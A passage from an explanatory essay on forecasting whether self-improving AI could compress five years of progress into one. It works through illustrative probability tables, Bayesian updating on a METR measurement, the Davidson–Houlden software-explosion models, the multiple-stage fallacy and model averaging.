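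Someone who prefers a capability index could judge the same events differently, so the forecaster should choose the measure in advance and name a substitute in case the index saturates.

### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, rough judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and another careful reader could choose quite different ones. They exclude METR's November report on Anthropic so that it can serve as new evidence afterwards.

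The first step is to estimate which class of system will carry the first sustained loop, meaning that AI systems do most of the work of improvement for several rounds in a row. The gains may shrink from round to round. Only one class can be first, so these chances, including the chance that no such loop ever starts, must add up to 1. The second step is to estimate, for each class, how likely its loop is to bring five years of progress in 12 months. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding up the products gives the total:

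| What carries the first sustained loop | Chance | Chance that it brings the event | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen model that rewrites its scaffold | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| A model that trains its own weights | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Successor training | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.195 |
| Self-rewriting code outside deep learning | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| None | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.225** |

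Successor training is the most likely to be first because AI companies are already pursuing it and it can change everything about the new model. The 0.30 reflects both the estimates that returns to research are above 1 and the reasons for doubt, mainly the limited supply of chips and the agents' weak research judgement.

The two rows above it have low second numbers because scaffold improvements hardly compounded over 200 rounds and self-training peaked within 15. Self-rewriting code outside deep learning gets 0.02 because nobody has built such a system that improves very far. One that did would not have to wait for long training runs, so its second number is 0.50. The 0 in the last row follows from the definitions, because without a sustained loop, AI would not have made five years of progress mainly through its own work.

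A probability of 0.225 over the 23 years from 2027 to 2049 is about 1.1% a year if the risk is constant. Someone who accepts 0.225 cannot also give the same event a 30% chance before 2035, because an event that happens before 2035 also happens before 2050.

### How much each number matters

Changing one number at a time shows which disagreements affect the answer:

| Change to the chance that the loop brings the event | New total |
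|---|---|
| Successor training, from 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Successor training, from 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.355 |
| Own weights, from 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Scaffold, from 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.245 |
| Self-rewriting code, from 0.50 to 1 | 0.235 |

Successor training accounts for 87% of the total, so evidence about it matters most. Even a proof that self-rewriting code would certainly cause the event would add only one percentage point, unless it also made such code more likely to come first. More theorems about Gödel machines would therefore help a forecaster much less than a good measurement of how much a chip shortage slows AI research.

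The calculation also works backwards. If two people accept the other numbers, but one gives the event a 50% chance and the other gives it 5%, the first must believe that a successor-training loop would bring it about 72% of the time, and the second must believe 3%. They can then argue about that number, which is more productive than arguing about the total.

### Updating on METR's measurement

New evidence changes the total through Bayes' rule. The odds are the probability that the event will happen divided by the probability that it won't, here 0.225 / 0.775, or about 0.29. Evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't doubles the odds to 0.58. Converting back to a probability gives 0.58 / 1.58, or about 0.37.

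METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before is an obvious candidate for such evidence. Whether it justifies a ratio of 2 depends on how likely it would be in each kind of world. A doubling would be unsurprising a few years before a much larger speed-up. But if the event came in the 2040s, after AI research had slowed down and recovered, there would be little reason to expect a doubling by 2026. A doubling could also happen in a world where the event never does, for instance because of a new training method or because AI tools helped a great deal and then stopped improving.

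The measurement could also be wrong. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to interpret the evidence. To include this, suppose a true doubling by now has a probability of 0.6 if the event is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling with probability 0.7 if there was one and 0.2 if there wasn't. The chance of its report is then

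- 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 if the event is coming, and
- 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35 if it isn't.

The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, and the total rises only to 0.29. So a ratio of 2 is defensible only for someone who trusts METR's measurement and thinks a doubling is much more than twice as likely if the event is coming.

The comparison period matters too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while the claim uses 2020 to 2025. If progress had already sped up by 2024, Anthropic's present pace is more than twice the average for 2020 to 2025, which is closer to the threshold of five times but still far from it.

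METR did not find strong bottlenecks, which also supports a higher ratio, because a shortage of data or chips is one of the main things that could stop the loop. But METR has little confidence in this finding, so the ratio should not rise by much.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, made only minor changes to his forecast. He had already made major ones, and he thinks anyone who now has to make a large change misjudged the earlier evidence. Both reactions can be reasonable, because the ratio depends on what a person already knew. The report contained less news for someone who had fully believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress.

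For the same reason, a single fact should be counted only once. Anthropic's own estimates, METR's report and the press coverage all concern the same acceleration at the same company. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by eight and raise the probability from 0.225 to 0.70. Staff surveys add little, because people's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable. With a ratio of 1.1, a survey would raise the probability from 0.225 to 0.24.

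A result can raise a probability only if the opposite result would have lowered it. In the example with a ratio of 1.4, a report of no doubling would have reduced the total to 0.18. Someone who would have dismissed that report as irrelevant can't treat the doubling as confirmation.

### Simulating with uncertain inputs

The 0.30 for successor training is a single guess that covers many uncertainties, which a Monte Carlo simulation can handle separately. The forecaster writes down a model and a range for each of its inputs. A computer then draws a random value from each range, runs the model, records the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. If five years of progress fit into one year in 30% of the runs, the simulated probability is 0.30.

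Tom Davidson built the best-known early model of this kind in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He divided a distance by a speed:

1. He guessed that the more capable AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him.
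2. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years. Growing 10,000-fold would then take eight years.
3. A more detailed model of investment and its bottlenecks raised this to 12 years. Adding the research that AI itself would do lowered it to five.
4. Simulating with ranges for all inputs lowered the median to about three years. One reason was that AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI would already be speeding up its own development when the period began.

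Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for what the model left out. It had no sudden breakthroughs, and it ignored delays in training and using new systems. The table gives the number of years within which the passage would be complete, with the stated probability:

| Probability | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
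| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

The medians are almost the same, but his own range is much wider at both ends. The simulated passage took less than a year in somewhere between 10% and 20% of runs, while his own probability was about 25%. He would have said about 40% if he had thought that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms needed around 10³¹ operations instead of his median of 10³⁶. His guess about an input that nobody could measure therefore mattered more than his adjustment for everything missing from the model.

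These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They predate most of the evidence about AI systems doing research, and Davidson's model put the median date for human-level AI at 2043. They also describe a different event, a transition that starts well below human level and could be quick because of spending on chips. The usual meaning of a fast takeoff is closer to the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and Davidson's best guess for that step was less than a year.

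The online writer niplav suspects in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (2024) that even this is too slow, mainly because the model treats the human brain as roughly the limit of efficiency. niplav gives an 80% probability that the best possible algorithms for thinking are far better than the brain's, and a 40% probability that AI could move towards that limit within days. If the 40% assumes that the first claim is true, the probability of both is 32%.

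The reasoning behind the 40% comes from programming, where an algorithm that is 99% finished usually doesn't work at all, so the last step can bring the whole benefit. Trained networks usually improve gradually, which is evidence against this reasoning. The credences would be hard to score even in hindsight, because "far better" and "move towards" have no threshold.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

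Davidson returned to the question with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do all AI research and ask how much progress would follow from better software alone. Their model has three main inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
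| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace |

They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about 20% for more than ten years. The probability for more than five years should fall between the two. Both estimates assume full automation of AI research, so they are comparable with the 0.30 in the successor-training row, not the total of 0.225.

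A simple version of their simulation assumes that the initial speed-up lies between 2 and 32, with each doubling in that range equally likely, and that the pace then stays constant for a year. For the claim to hold, software research must go about ten times as fast. The range contains four doublings (2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32), and about 1.7 of them lie above 10, so the probability is 1.7 / 4, or about 0.42.

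The result depends heavily on the range. Halving both ends, to 1 and 16, lowers the probability to 0.17, and doubling them, to 4 and 64, raises it to 0.67. Nobody knows the speed-up from full automation to within a factor of two, so we can't use this simulation to tell whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.6.

One critic made this objection in an online discussion of the paper. Davidson and Houlden had estimated that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient, and the critic asked why the upper figure wasn't three million. The critic also pointed out that many of the inputs behind the speed-up were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Forty pages of equations and simulations could make readers think the conclusion is based on much more evidence than it is.

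Davidson accepted much of this. He agreed that the limits of software were more uncertain than the range implied, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. He and Houlden added a sentence to the paper saying that the estimate of the limits involves a fair amount of guesswork. But he defended the simulation. The core of the model is four lines of code, so anyone can see how the inputs lead to the result and try different ones. Leaving out the calculation would keep the guesses but make them harder to criticise.

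He also argued that the ranges contain some information. Ten years of progress would require software to become about ten billion times as efficient. That is a large gain compared with machine learning's progress so far, and more than many other technologies have achieved in total. Even if r starts above 1, it could well fall below 1 along the way.

Davidson's defence is convincing but limited. A simulation correctly calculates what a set of guesses implies, which people are bad at doing in their heads, but it cannot improve the guesses. The criticism about limits matters more for claims about larger amounts of progress. A higher upper limit could greatly change the probability of 15 years of progress, but it would hardly change the probability of five years, which would fit below even the lowest limit in the range.

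### Multiplying stages

Another way to estimate the 0.30 is to list everything that has to happen. Suppose a successor-training loop brings the event only if

1. AI can do nearly all AI research, including choosing the experiments,
2. the available chips allow enough experiments,
3. training runs become short enough,
4. the gains do not fade within a few months, and
5. companies and governments do not stop the process.

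If each of the five conditions has a probability of 0.7 and the forecaster multiplies them, the result is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they are not. An AI that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, so if the first condition is true, the second becomes more likely. If AI found much more efficient algorithms, long training runs and a shortage of experiments would both matter less.

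Each factor should be a conditional probability, the chance of one stage given that all the earlier ones have happened. With factors of 0.7, 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.43. In the main example, the first method would give a total of 0.14 and the second 0.31.

Yudkowsky describes this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of 1.6%. Once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Silver should have seen that if Trump passed four difficult stages, he was probably a strong candidate. The low initial forecast was not necessarily the error, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes.

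People also dislike giving probabilities close to 1. A 75% chance of nomination could mean roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another reference page, points out that the 90% would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support it. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will give any ten-stage event a probability of at most 11%.

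Multiplying stages is still valid when the numbers are conditional and every stage is necessary. Yudkowsky had criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman replied in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that all his figures were conditional and that he knew of only one likely route to success. Conditional probabilities can also be lower than unconditional ones. If the first four stages happened, governments would see AI advancing at an alarming pace and might be more likely to intervene. If that lowered the last factor from 0.9 to 0.5, the product would fall from 0.43 to 0.24.

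It is just as easy to err in the opposite direction, so a long list of ways an event could happen deserves as much suspicion as a long list of stages. Someone who wants the event to look likely can list ten ways and give each a modest 10% chance. If the ways are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%.

### Routes that the calculation omits

The main example leaves out at least two routes to the event. One is through a later loop, since the example counts only what the first sustained loop achieves. If a successor-training loop follows a scaffold or self-training loop before 2050 in half of cases, and has the same 0.30 chance of bringing the event, the later loop has a 0.15 chance of doing so in each of these two rows. If that chance is independent of what the first loop achieves, the scaffold row rises from 0.05 to 0.19, the self-training row from 0.10 to 0.24, and the total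 from 0.225 to about 0.26.

The estimate also omits hardware, even though AI could speed up its own progress by designing and making better chips. Forethought estimates that each feedback loop could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. A deadline of 2050 leaves time to build the factories. If the hardware loops caused the event in 5% of the cases where software did not, the total probability would rise further, to about 0.30.

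The two additions use no new evidence, but together they raise the total about as much as METR's report does with a ratio of 1.4. The 5% is only a guess, but leaving the route out means guessing 0%, which is harder to defend. Omissions can also make a total too high. For example, the 0.30 for successor training may not allow enough for war, regulation or a fall in investment.

### Averaging models

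A forecast based on one model also carries that model's errors. Suppose a growth model gives the event a 1% chance, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the event has a 30% chance. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, nearly four times the model's estimate. Forecasters should therefore rarely use an extreme result without adjusting it, because the chance that the model is wrong is often larger than the probability it produces.

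Averaging several models extends this idea. The forecaster weights each model by how likely it is to be the right one. For successor training, the models might be these:

| Model | Weight | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour can replace most experiments | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| The supply of chips sets the pace | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| AI behaves like earlier technologies that sped up | 0.2 | 0.30 |

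The weighted average is 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.30. The first two models' estimates differ by a factor of five, so hardly anyone who believes either model would accept 0.30.

Evidence can change the models' weights. Suppose the first model gave a 50% chance of a measured doubling by now, the second 20% and the third 30%. After METR's report, their weights become about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. The average rises from 0.30 to 0.37, and the total rises from 0.225 to 0.27. This is another way to do the Bayesian update, so using both methods on the same report would count it twice.

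The method of averaging can matter as much as the weights. The ordinary average of 2% and 50% is 26%. Some forecasters average the odds instead, multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives 12.5%. The ordinary average is appropriate when one of several models is right and the forecaster doesn't know which. Averaging the odds gives more influence to confident forecasts, which can make sense when the forecasts come from people with different information.

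Models that share an assumption also aren't independent evidence. If five growth models use the same estimate of how fast algorithms improve, an error in that estimate affects all of them, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Ranges and single numbers

The inputs do not justify the three digits in 0.225. Moving 0.05 of the probability from successor training to "none" changes the total by 0.015. "About 20%" better reflects the inputs' precision, though even its first digit could easily be wrong.

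Some philosophers and statisticians go further and argue that a person with such poor evidence should not have a single probability at all. They propose imprecise credences, which represent a belief with a set of probabilities. For example, someone may give a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to either of two unknown boxers winning a match, but the first figure rests on good evidence and the second on none. Imprecise credences can express this difference by giving heads exactly 0.5 and each boxer a range of perhaps 0.2 to 0.8.

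Bayes' rule works with a range because it applies to every probability in the range. If the total probability lies between 0.095 and 0.355, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves it to between 0.17 and 0.52. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2, the new range is 0.11 to 0.52. The range widened even though the forecaster learned something, partly because the strength of the evidence was also uncertain.

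The ends of a range are guesses too, and a forecaster can give a range so wide that almost no outcome would contradict it. Someone who allows every probability between 0 and 1 can never learn from evidence, because applying Bayes' rule to all of them gives the same range again.

A range may also leave a decision unsettled. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of damage if the event happened. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the probability is above 0.20. A forecaster with a single estimate of 0.29 would pay for it, but one with a range of 0.11 to 0.52 needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case or using the middle of the range.

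It usually makes sense to state both a single probability and a range. People need the single number to make a decision, and the range shows how far new evidence or a good argument could move it. Two forecasters may both say 0.225, one because all their models give that number and the other because one model gives 0.40 and another gives 0.05. They would make the same choice today, but the second has much more to gain from waiting for a measurement that could distinguish between the two models, as long as waiting does little harm.
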